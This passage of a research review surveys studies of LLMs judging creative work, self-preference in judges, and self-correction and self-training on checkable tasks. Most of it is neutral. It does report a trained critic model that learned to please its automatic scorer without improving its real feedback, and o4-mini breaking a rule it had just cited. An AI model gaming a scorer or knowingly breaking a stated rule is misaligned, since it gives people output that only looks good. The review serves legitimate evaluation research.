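Producing and judging appear to rely on much of the same knowledge, but in different ways. Models trained on plain statements learned both to recall and to recognise the same facts, which would be surprising if the two abilities were independent. Yet later training could remove a model's ability to recall facts but leave its ability to recognise them, or change what it recalled without changing what it accepted. Neither ability is always stronger, so developers need to test both whenever they retrain a model.

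It is unclear how far these findings apply to the largest models. The training experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the arithmetic circuits come from models with fewer than 4 billion. Larger models may connect producing and judging better, or may write out enough intermediate work that the order of their layers matters less. The comparison with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 can't settle this, because nobody controlled what those models learned.

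The facts and sums also required only one step and had one right answer. A research idea may depend on a dozen claims and fail because they do not fit together, even if a model can recognise each one as true. Recognising that Hoibalbali cures a disease is much simpler than judging whether a proposed drug is worth testing.

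## How well models judge creative work

A model needs something like taste to revise its own story, and human readers' opinions are the closest thing to an answer key for taste. Researchers therefore have people and an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares texts) rate the same work, then check how well the ratings agree.

### Two hundred stories and one judge

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked 115 people and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rate stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise and elaboration (richness of detail). The stories were 100 that people had posted on Reddit and 100 new ones by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither the human raters nor Llama knew who had written each story. Llama rated one quality at a time,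 so that its score for a story's fluency could not affect its score for originality.

The readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and the AI stories 5.00. Every AI story got a perfect score, so the judge could not have picked the best one, as a model must when choosing among its own drafts.

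The judge's scores for the human stories varied a little more. Tutone and colleagues compared them with the readers' scores using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Only elaboration, at 0.31, exceeded 0.30.

If there are no ties, tau (τ) is the share of story pairs that the judge and the readers rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The chance that they agree on the better of two stories is then (1 + τ)/2. This is about 62% for creativity, 66% for elaboration and 51% for surprise, compared with 50% for random guessing.

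But the judge's scores contained many ties. Suppose it gave 90 of the human stories a 5 and ten a 4, which would produce the average of 4.90. It would then have scored the two stories differently in only 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Tutone and colleagues used a version of tau that adjusts for ties. If the readers' averages had no ties, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that the judge ranked about 77% of those 900 pairs the same way as the readers. Tossing a coin for the other pairs would bring overall agreement down to 55%. A judge like this might be of some use for rejecting the weakest stories, but not for choosing among the others.

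The study tested only one judge, an open model from 2024. Each story had only about two human ratings, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the readers' scores. Most readers were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in machine translation.

### Novelty, usefulness and brand names

In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) first asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how important 26 qualities are to a product's creativity. Qualities related to novelty averaged 6.07, and those related to usefulness averaged 4.13. Feasibility got only 3.35. Earlier research had found that people treat all 26 qualities as signs of creativity, but the models' average rating was above the midpoint for only 17.

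The models may not apply the standards they describe in these ratings. People can also neglect usefulness. In the first study by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers' overall scores for research ideas barely correlated with feasibility.

In Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, the six models and three trained people rated 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The correlation between each model's scores and the people's average ranged from 0.41 to 0.52, and the models' average score had a correlation of 0.50. Models that had rated more qualities as important agreed better with people, although six models are too few to establish a pattern.

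The third experiment used descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Adding a sentence about a detail such as the brand's prestige raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01. Lyu and colleagues count this as a divergence from human judgement, but ignoring the brand may make the models better at judging the idea.

### Would another person do better?

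A correlation of 0.5 is only disappointing if people agree with each other more than that. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the reliability of a single rater was 0.45, meaning that a bit less than half the variation in one person's ratings reflected differences between the ideas that other raters also saw. This is enough to estimate how well one more person's ratings would correlate with the average of k others:

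r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

where r is the reliability of one rater. With r at 0.45 and three raters, the answer is 0.57. The best model, at 0.52, was therefore only slightly worse than a fourth trained person would probably have been.

*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) reports the most favourable result for an LLM judge of literary writing. After meetings to align their scoring, two people rated 200 short Persian texts, half of them by GPT-3.5. For each of four qualities, they answered three questions, such as whether a sentence resembled a famous poem or proverb. The table shows how closely the two people agreed with each other, and how closely Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with their average. A score of 1 would mean identical ratings.

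| Quality | Human texts: two people | Human texts: Claude | GPT-3.5 texts: two people | GPT-3.5 texts: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Flexibility | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Elaboration | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Claude agreed with the two people on the human-written texts nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Its agreement with them was noticeably lower on the texts by GPT-3.5, and this result matters more for self-critique because those texts are machine-written. The choice of model as judge also mattered, since GPT-4o's agreement on the fluency of the human-written texts was −0.26.

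A follow-up by largely the same team was less encouraging. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people and seven models rate 200 texts from the same collection, again half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. The next table shows how well the models' ratings correlated, on average, with the five people's average rating. The last column applies the formula above to the paper's reliability figures. These estimates are rough and may be a little low, because the reliability figures also fall when raters rank texts similarly but use the scale differently.

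| Quality | Average model | Estimate for a sixth person |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Elaboration | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Fluency | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Creativity overall | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.22 |

By this estimate, the models were about as good as another person at judging overall creativity and better at judging originality. They were worse at judging whether a text was moving or beautiful.

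The most likely explanation for why the two Persian studies differ is how well their human raters agreed. The two raters in the 2025 study had agreement scores of 0.42 to 0.78, but the 2026 figures imply a reliability of only about 0.12 to 0.20 for a single rater, which makes the average rating too noisy for any judge to match closely. Genre can't explain the difference, because both studies used the same kind of text.

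The rating method probably contributed. The 2026 raters gave each quality a single score from 1 to 3 and completed 1,200 scores in about two hours, or one every six seconds. The rubric had also changed. "Fluency" meant natural, grammatical Persian in 2025 and the number of ideas in 2026. Genre may still explain part of the gap between the 2025 result and that of Tutone and colleagues, whose readers judged whole stories without training in a shared standard.

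Modarres and colleagues also found that rewording the questions changed the scores a lot. Claude's fluency scores before and after the rewording correlated at only 0.33. Having several models vote or debate gave no consistent improvement. For elaboration, counting the different content words in a text matched human ratings better than Claude did.

Other comparisons fit the idea that model judges do best where people have a clear standard. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 89.9% agreement between the judge and people, and 91.6% among people, on concrete matters such as whether a story follows its prompt or belongs to a given genre. For reports on research ideas, *The Alien Space of Science* shows 68% agreement between the judge and individual experts and 58% between experts, though from only ten pairs of reports.

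*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model, picked the story people preferred 73% of the time, and models trained on such preferences did so 78% of the time. These results are much better than Llama's, but the pairs may have been easier to tell apart.

A model's judgments of creative work may match one group of people better than another. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that a model's novelty scores helped predict the preferences of both writing experts and the general public. The model's scores for whether expressions made sense in context helped predict only the public's preferences.

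### Do judges favour their own writing?

Tutone and colleagues found that their judge scored AI stories higher than human ones, and they call this self-preference. The judge was a Llama model and none of the stories came from one, so this was at most a preference for AI writing in general. Some readers also prefer AI writing. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), people found the AI story more enjoyable than the human one in 67% of ratings. But the readers in Tutone and colleagues' study rated AI and human stories about equally, so the judge favoured AI stories more than they did.

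Self-preference in the strict sense means that a judge favours text it wrote. Panickssery and colleagues reported this for news summaries in 2024 and linked it to models' ability to recognise their own text. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated that experiment and three others with a new control. A judge that finds a question hard may choose its own worse answer because it cannot tell which answer is better. The researchers therefore measured how much more often a judge chose its own worse answer than an equally bad one from another model.

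On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. On a test of general requests, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers. But among the Qwen2.5 models on the same test, the remaining bias rose from about zero in the smallest model to 4.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 11.9 points in the 32-billion-parameter one.

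*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from all four model families tested favoured their own family's answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The judges compared answers to 194 general prompts. Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse, which initially made the Qwen judge look heavily biased towards Qwen and the Yi judge look neutral. The researchers corrected for this by comparing how different judges scored the same family's answers. Yi's answers, for example, won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others.

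The order of the answers was a bigger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges named a different winner in 55.4% of pairs. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, reports no family preference after adjusting for the quality of the answers.

Part of the family effect seems to come from familiarity. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to the words in their own family's answers as to those in other answers, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Favoring familiar text would be a serious fault in a judge of creative work, because original writing is often hard to predict.

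*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Training made the models' own stories clearly more predictable, but it did not measurably increase their preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges.

As a basic check, language models acting as judges had to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was "better", but every trained judge failed when asked which was "more creative", and one picked the scrambled version 87% of the time. These models are small, but the result shows that a judgment of creativity can depend heavily on one word in the prompt.

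### Feedback on damaged stories

A score does not tell a writer what to change. To test written feedback, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, made three damaged versions of each of 326 short stories. They deleted a sentence, swapped two neighbouring sentences, or translated the story into German and back ten times. Eight models then gave feedback on the originals and the damaged versions. The prompt told them to call a story "perfect as-is" if they found no problems. These percentages are calculated from the paper's totals:

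| Model | Intact stories called perfect | Damaged stories called perfect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 40% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 4% |

GPT-3.5's praise depended very little on whether the story was damaged. Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely praised a damaged story, but it also criticized most of the intact ones.

Some of the damage may have been harmless. When a model called a damaged story perfect, human raters agreed 30% to 42% of the time, depending on the type of damage. When a model called an intact story perfect, they agreed only 58% of the time. The raters also disagreed with each other more on this question than on any other, with an agreement score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

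When the models did make suggestions, these were usually sensible but often missed the main problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated GPT-4's suggestions 0.83 for whether they would improve the story, 0.76 for whether they would fix its biggest problem and 0.59 for whether they would repair the deliberate damage. Across all the models, suggestions were less likely to repair missing or misplaced sentences than damage from repeated translation. Asking a model to find the one problem in a story worked worse than asking it for a list of feedback. All eight models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

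In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) used the human ratings from that study to train a better critic. They first trained three scoring models to predict whether people would say feedback addressed the biggest problem, was specific to the story and would improve it if followed. Then they had Gemma 2 9B write eight pieces of feedback on each story and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Five people with writing or editing experience rated the results from 1 to 5.

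| Source of feedback | Addresses the biggest problem | Would improve the story | Constructive overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Gemma, before this training | 4.23 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, trained on all three scores | 4.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, trained only on improvement | 4.45 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

Training helped, although Gemma was already ahead of Gemini without it. The raters judged the feedback itself, not stories revised using it, and their agreement was only 0.31.

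On the stories from Rashkin and colleagues' study, training Gemma on all three scores raised the scoring model's average rating for identifying a story's biggest problem from 0.67 to 0.93. The rating also rose on the two other story collections that Stahl and colleagues used. But the human raters, who saw feedback on all three collections, gave 4.23 before training and 4.24 after it. Gemma had apparently learned to write feedback that the scoring model rated highly without getting better at finding what was most wrong with a story, which is a risk of training a critic on automatic ratings.

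## Experiments on self-correction where answers can be checked

Questions in mathematics, logic and trivia have answer keys, so researchers can count how many wrong answers a revision corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. It is harder to tell whether a critic has found the right fault in a story, because readers often disagree about what is wrong with it.

In the basic procedure, a model answers a question, criticises its answer, and answers again with the criticism in view. Some researchers combine the last two steps. Self-correction is called intrinsic if the model gets no outside information about whether its first answer was right.

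### The arithmetic of revision

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and d the damage rate (the share of right answers that it makes wrong). Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − a)r − ad

Accuracy rises only if the repair rate r is greater than d × a/(1 − a), where d is the damage rate and a is the initial accuracy. At 90% accuracy, a/(1 − a) is 0.9/0.1, so the repair rate must be more than nine times the damage rate, because there are nine right answers the model could spoil for every wrong one it could repair.

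The table shows what happens to models that all repair 30% of their wrong answers and damage 5% of their right ones.

| Accuracy before | Repaired (points) | Damaged (points) | Change | Repair rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0 | 2.5 | +12.5 | 5% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 3.75 | +3.75 | 15% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 45% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 4.75 | −3.25 | 95% |

If the rates stayed the same from round to round, repeated revision would move every model's accuracy towards r/(r + d), about 86% here, raising it for models that start below that level and lowering it for those that start above.

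Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports a real case of this effect among 29 open models. Llama 3.1 8B, tested on school mathematics, and Llama 3.1 70B, tested on yes/no reading questions, each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the larger model. Yet accuracy rose 25.5 points for the smaller model, which had started at 17.4%, and fell 1.1 points for the larger one, which had started at 89.3% and so had few wrong answers to correct.

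The formula holds exactly as a matter of arithmetic, but it doesn't explain how models revise their answers. Reitich stresses in *Correction and Corruption* (2026) that the two rates describe a particular model, prompt and set of questions, and can change when any of these changes.

### How the dispute began

The argument over intrinsic self-correction began with models that are now several generations old. Early studies reported large gains, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The program ended the loop as soon as the model reached the correct answer, so revision could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

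Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help. These are the percentages of right answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, stopping when right | One round, unaided | Two rounds, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
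| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

When an answer key shows which answers are wrong, even random guessing looks like self-correction. CommonSenseQA gives five options, so after one wrong answer, two guesses among the other four would find the right one half the time. This would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by self-correcting with the key.

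The GPT-4 results come from only 200 questions per test. On GSM8K, its score fell from 191 right answers to 183, or four percentage points, after one unaided round of self-correction. Reitich points out that these totals are consistent with any repair rate from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 may have repaired none of its nine wrong answers and made eight right ones wrong, or repaired all nine and made 17 right ones wrong.

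Huang and colleagues also pointed out that self-correction can seem more effective than it is if comparisons ignore the number of responses it uses. Having several copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers raised its GSM8K score from 76.7% to 83.0%, using nine responses per question. But a majority vote among nine independent answers raised it to 88.2%.

Starting from a poor prompt can also make self-correction look more effective than it is. In an earlier study, models had to write text that included a given set of concepts, and the revision prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. Self-correction appeared to raise the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any self-correction and 75.1% after it.

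### Adding tools, and what a fair test requires

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) let models check their answers with external tools. The model searched Google for evidence about its answer, or ran its program and read the result, before writing a critique and revising. The researchers also repeated the procedure without the tools. The table gives the percentages of correct answers for the version of GPT-3.5 that ChatGPT used at the time.

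| Test | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (facts) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP (mathematics with tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that feedback from tools is crucial. Their results on factual questions support this, since most of the gain disappeared without search. The mathematics results support it less well, because the model kept 4.5 of the 5.7 points it had gained on GSM8K and 12 of the 14 on TabMWP without running any code. However, an older model, text-davinci-003, lost 1.8 points on GSM8K without the tool.

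Searching before the first answer might also have helped as much as searching after it. A method that searches while working out its first answer scored 39.1% on HotpotQA, close to the 40.3% for revision with search. Revising those better first answers with further searches lowered the score to 37.9%, but on AmbigNQ the same step raised it from 52.0% to 60.4%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned such problems into a checklist in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* In a fair test, the correction process must not use the right answers. The first answer must be the best the model can give, with a strong prompt and, where possible, the same tools and training as the revision. Researchers who claim that self-correction is better than other methods must compare it with methods that use a similar amount of computation, such as voting.

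By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks. The exception was tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as the lists that Chain of Verification breaks into separate questions. They concluded that the main difficulty was producing feedback, since models could usually revise well when given a reliable account of the error. Their survey covers work up to May 2024.

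Weak first answers are still a problem in newer work. In Zhang's results, Qwen2.5 7B started at only 21.7% on GSM8K, while the older Qwen2 7B scored 76.4% on school mathematics in experiments by Song and colleagues. Zhang's first prompts probably got much less out of these models than they could do, so part of Llama 3.1 8B's 25.5-point gain may have come from a second attempt at a badly posed question.

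### Where unaided revision helps

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on seven tasks, counting the two halves of one benchmark separately. Averaged over the models, revision significantly improved results on every task, but how often it corrected wrong answers and how often it made right answers wrong varied greatly.

Gains were clearest on satisfiability, a standard logic problem. A formula combines conditions such as "A or not B", "B or C" and "not A or not C", and the model must make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. As with sudoku, a solution can be hard to find but is quick to check, in this case by substituting the values into the formula. For example, all three conditions hold when A and B are true and C is false.

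The table covers this task and two others. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. The last three rows are calculated from the published shares of repaired and damaged answers.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | DeepSeek V3.1, satisfiability | DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 35.0% | 78.6% | 13.5% |
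| Repaired (points) | 12.75 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| Damaged (points) | 13.25 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Accuracy after | 34.5% | 92.7% | 20.0% |
| Repair rate | 19.6% | 68% | 17.3% |
| Damage rate | 37.9% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Repair rate needed to break even | 20.4% | 1.9% | 9.8% |

Haiku's accuracy on BBEH hardly changed because it replaced more than a third of its right answers with wrong ones and corrected almost exactly as many wrong answers. DeepSeek corrected itself successfully on satisfiability problems. The percentages fit a test of 234 formulas, so it probably corrected 34 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

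These differences depend on the task as well as the model. On satisfiability, Haiku repaired 17.9 points and damaged nothing at all.

DeepSeek replaced nearly two thirds of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam with wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only because it had so few right answers to begin with. A model that often changes its answers can improve its accuracy in this way even if it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

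To find out what makes a task suitable for self-correction, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task in BBEH on how easily a model could check an answer and how much reasoning the task required. Average gains correlated at 0.65 with ease of checking and at 0.54 with reasoning required. Tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss. The correlations rely on ratings by language models and cover a single benchmark, but they agree with the exception Kamoi and colleagues had made for easily checked tasks.

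Haiku did worse after self-correction in Codenames, a game with no single right answer. A player invents a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the clue was good, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved at least slightly.

The wording of the request also affects how readily a model changes its answer. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same answers to yes/no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while stronger encouragement to switch added more errors than corrections.

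Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting among several answers. Their results therefore show that unaided revision can improve an answer, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

### Whether a second look adds anything

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared models with people under the same conditions. Each answered a question, saw that answer again, and could keep it or change it. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. GPT-4o's fell from 80.1% to 78.7%, and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went from 94.8% to 95.3%. For four of the five models, revising was statistically indistinguishable from answering again from scratch.

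The models did worse when they had to guess a film reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. A second look increased the average squared error of all five models (from 1.59 to 2.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) but reduced people's from 2.43 to 2.00. Tao and colleagues report the same general pattern in GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

When models revised answers from other sources, they tended to move them towards what they would have said themselves. This improved answers from weaker sources but worsened those from equal or stronger ones.

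Tao and colleagues explain these results with an argument from information theory. A model given only the question and its own answer has no new information, so its uncertainty about the right answer cannot decrease.

The argument would be conclusive for a reasoner with unlimited time, but real models do limited work on each answer. A logical formula already determines which solutions are valid, but checking still requires a candidate solution and the work of substituting its values into the formula. DeepSeek's 34 repairs on satisfiability required more work but no new information. The argument is more convincing for the film ratings, where rereading a guess gives the model nothing definite to calculate.

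### Detecting, locating and repairing errors

A model can fail at self-correction because it misses its errors or because it can't fix them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured error detection and correction separately. Three models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li then showed each model its own wrong solutions and asked whether each solution was right, where the error was, and what the correct solution would be.

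| Model | Accuracy | Errors detected | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 | 26 of 168 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 | 19 of 148 |

Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but corrected 29% of them when asked to check and correct its work. It may simply have solved those problems again and got them right the second time.

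Li's main conclusion is that stronger models are worse at repairing their errors, because the errors they still make are "deeper". The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek repaired five of 30 errors (16.7%), and the 95% interval, from 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both other models. Three more repairs would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The models also classified their own errors as deep or shallow, although Li was partly studying how poorly models judge their own errors.

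The paper says that hints about an error's location hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired more errors with hints than without. The hints came from each model's own attempt to find the error, so inaccurate hints may have misled the other two. The results don't show how accurate hints would affect repairs.

Li tested only wrong solutions, so the study doesn't show how often self-correction makes right answers wrong. DeepSeek had about 470 right answers, and spoiling six of them would have outweighed its five repairs. Similarly, GPT-3.5's high detection rate might mean only that it tends to call solutions wrong, whether or not they are.

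Correcting errors can be hard for a model even when it is told what they are. *CCTU* (2026) tests models on using software tools under complicated constraints and gives them detailed feedback when they break one. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, all the other models corrected fewer than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. Letting models reason first helped some of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but made others worse. The paper suggests that, for the models that got worse, reasoning reinforced a wrong approach.

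### Training on a model's own verdicts

A model could also use its criticism to train itself, so that its first answers improve. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested this on puzzles in which each islander either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which from what the islanders say.

In the simplest version, the model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The researchers labelled a solution right or wrong if at least 60% of its verdicts agreed (they also tried other thresholds), and otherwise discarded it. They then trained the model to make solutions labelled right more probable relative to those labelled wrong. In a second version, the model criticised and revised a solution labelled wrong until it judged the result right, and the researchers trained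 it on the original and the revision as a pair.

The training puzzles had two or three islanders, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved by three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The third column gives the result for the best threshold.

| Parameters | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
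| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The largest model learned almost as much from its own criticism as from the true answers, but the smallest learned almost nothing from its own, and three of the four thresholds lowered the smallest model's accuracy.

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model must solve about 30% of the puzzles beforehand for its verdicts to provide more signal than noise. This threshold is approximate because none of the Gemma models started between 7.8% and 31.0%. Qwen2.5 7B, which started at 17.3%, gained about 2 points from its own verdicts and 13 from the true answers.

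The verdicts used for training did not have to be very accurate. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model initially accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, an accuracy of 55%. After training on such verdicts, it accepted 31 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, an accuracy of 72%. The smallest model started at 51%, barely better than chance.

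The researchers also measured the effect of one round of revision on 100 solutions by the 4-billion-parameter model. Revision corrected 27 of the 41 wrong solutions but made 12 of the 59 right ones wrong, raising accuracy by 15 points. By the formula, the same rates would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 90% by nearly 12 points.

Three rounds of self-training raised this model's chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. Training therefore mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve, without noticeably widening the range it could solve.

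The gains were also smaller when Qi and colleagues used a more varied collection of mathematical questions, some without answers that a program could check. The same model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on a set of competition problems and did not improve on GSM8K. The researchers suspect that the model could not reliably tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning on open-ended questions.

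### Models that revise before they answer

Reasoning models often check their working before they give a final answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They used another language model to mark every point where the working reached a possible final answer, and treated everything after the first such point as reflection.

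More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, which is the correct outcome when the answer is right. Usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Depending on the model, reflections made up 17% to 48% of the text. They raised accuracy in all eight models, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, unlike in the unaided tests by Huang and colleagues. But the models got most of their correct answers before any reflection.

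Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on solutions that contained either one or six candidate answers. Training on solutions with six answers made the models about 4 points more accurate. Nearly all of that gain was in their first answers, so seeing more checking had taught the models to solve problems better rather than to correct themselves.

The study does not count corrections that a model makes before its first candidate answer. If a model makes an error in its third line and fixes it in the fourth, the study records only a good first answer. Much of the useful self-correction in reasoning models may happen at this earlier stage.

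Solutions in which a model visibly changes its mind are less likely to be right, at least with small models. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such shifts in about 2.5% of solutions by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen, 20% of the solutions with a shift were right, compared with about 65% of the others. Most of the difference arose because shifts were more common on hard problems, but among attempts at the same problem, those with a shift were still right about 7 percentage points less often.

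Models can also fail to find a new approach when they reflect. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) had models produce test questions under rules such as not copying existing ones. Reflection helped every model, but in 85% of 567 attempts the model repeated the same type of failure. Reasoning models were no better. o4-mini once mentioned the rule against copying and chose a prohibited question anyway. A plain request to try again worked about as well as two of the more detailed reflection prompts.

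Asking a reasoning model to revise its finished answer has produced small gains and small losses. In the study by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro solved 97% of the satisfiability problems at first and all of them after revision, but gained only about one point on each half of BBEH. In Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers on GSM8K and damaged 31 of its 1,220 right ones. Its repair rate was more than ten times its damage rate, yet it still ended up four answers worse off. (About half of its first attempts had run out of space before the reasoning was complete, so the test may underrate it.)

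The newest models still differ widely in how well they review their own decisions. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when an error in a simulation changes which design they should recommend. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong, for a gain of one point. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by returning to sound recommendations they had wrongly abandoned the first time.

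## Experiments on self-revision of writing and ideas

Researchers cannot count what a revision fixes or breaks in a story or research idea, so they use ratings, checklists and measures of how much one text differs from others. These methods cover three separate outcomes: quality (how good a judge finds a text), novelty (how far it departs from earlier work) and variety (how much a model's outputs differ from one another).

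Revision can raise the quality, novelty or diversity of a model's writing while lowering another of the three. Suppose a model drafts ten stories about a lighthouse keeper and then revises each one. The new plots are clearer, but in all ten the lighthouse turns out to be alive. Quality has risen, and each story may be less like older lighthouse stories, yet the ten are now more alike.

### Self-Refine

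Much of this research builds on Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. A single model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, repeating the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. The method requires no extra training, only instructions and a few examples. In one example, the task is to find an acronym for "Radio Detecting and Ranging". The model drafts RDR, notes that the acronym should be relevant and easy to pronounce, and revises it to RADAR.

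Madaan and colleagues compared revised outputs with ordinary ones on 150 examples per task. The table shows how often they preferred each.

| Task | Revised | Ordinary | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 75.0% | 21.4% | 3.6% |
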